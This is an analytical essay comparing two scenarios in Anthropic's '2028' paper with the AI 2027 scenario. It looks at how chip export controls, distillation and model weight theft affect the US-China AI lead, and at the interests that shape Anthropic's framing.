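In one of the two scenarios in Anthropic's *2028*, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones in 2028, without any theft of weights. China achieves this through distillation, data centres abroad, looser American rules on chip exports and weak controls on chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies also use American models to speed up their own research. Anthropic expects such a close race to pressure companies to release models without proper safety work and to make governments reluctant to regulate. These are much the same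 dangers as in AI 2027, though the race is close for different reasons.

In the other scenario, Washington tightens its chip controls and disrupts distillation. The United States then leads by 12 to 24 months, and China does not reach the abilities of 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. By comparison, the longest lag estimated above for AI 2027 without the theft was about nine months. If Anthropic is right, chips and distillation together could affect the lead more than one stolen model does. But the comparison is rough, because in AI 2027 far more research happens in a month in the summer of 2027 than in an ordinary month, and Anthropic does not describe the same acceleration.

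Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It competes with Chinese companies, supports tighter export controls and wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. The paper's two futures differ mainly in whether the government adopts policies like these. A theft of weights would partly be a failure of an AI company's own security, which fits less easily into a paper about what the government should do. The paper is evidence that a leading AI company considers a close race plausible without a theft, but the omission doesn't show that Anthropic thinks a theft is unlikely.

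Neither scenario isolates the effect of the theft. The AI Futures Project keeps the theft and changes the American side, while Anthropic leaves it out but also uses a different date and pace of research. No published branch of AI 2027 appears to remove only the theft. Kokotajlo told Sun in 2025 that the group was working on two more branches and hoped others would add their own. A contest had brought in only about 15 entries, mostly of low quality.

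Kokotajlo also said that writing a scenario year by year makes him think about questions he would otherwise miss. To write a branch without the theft, the group would have to decide how fast DeepCent's research could go after February 2027 with only its own models and leaked secrets. In the original story, DeepCent gets the stolen Agent-2 before that question comes up.
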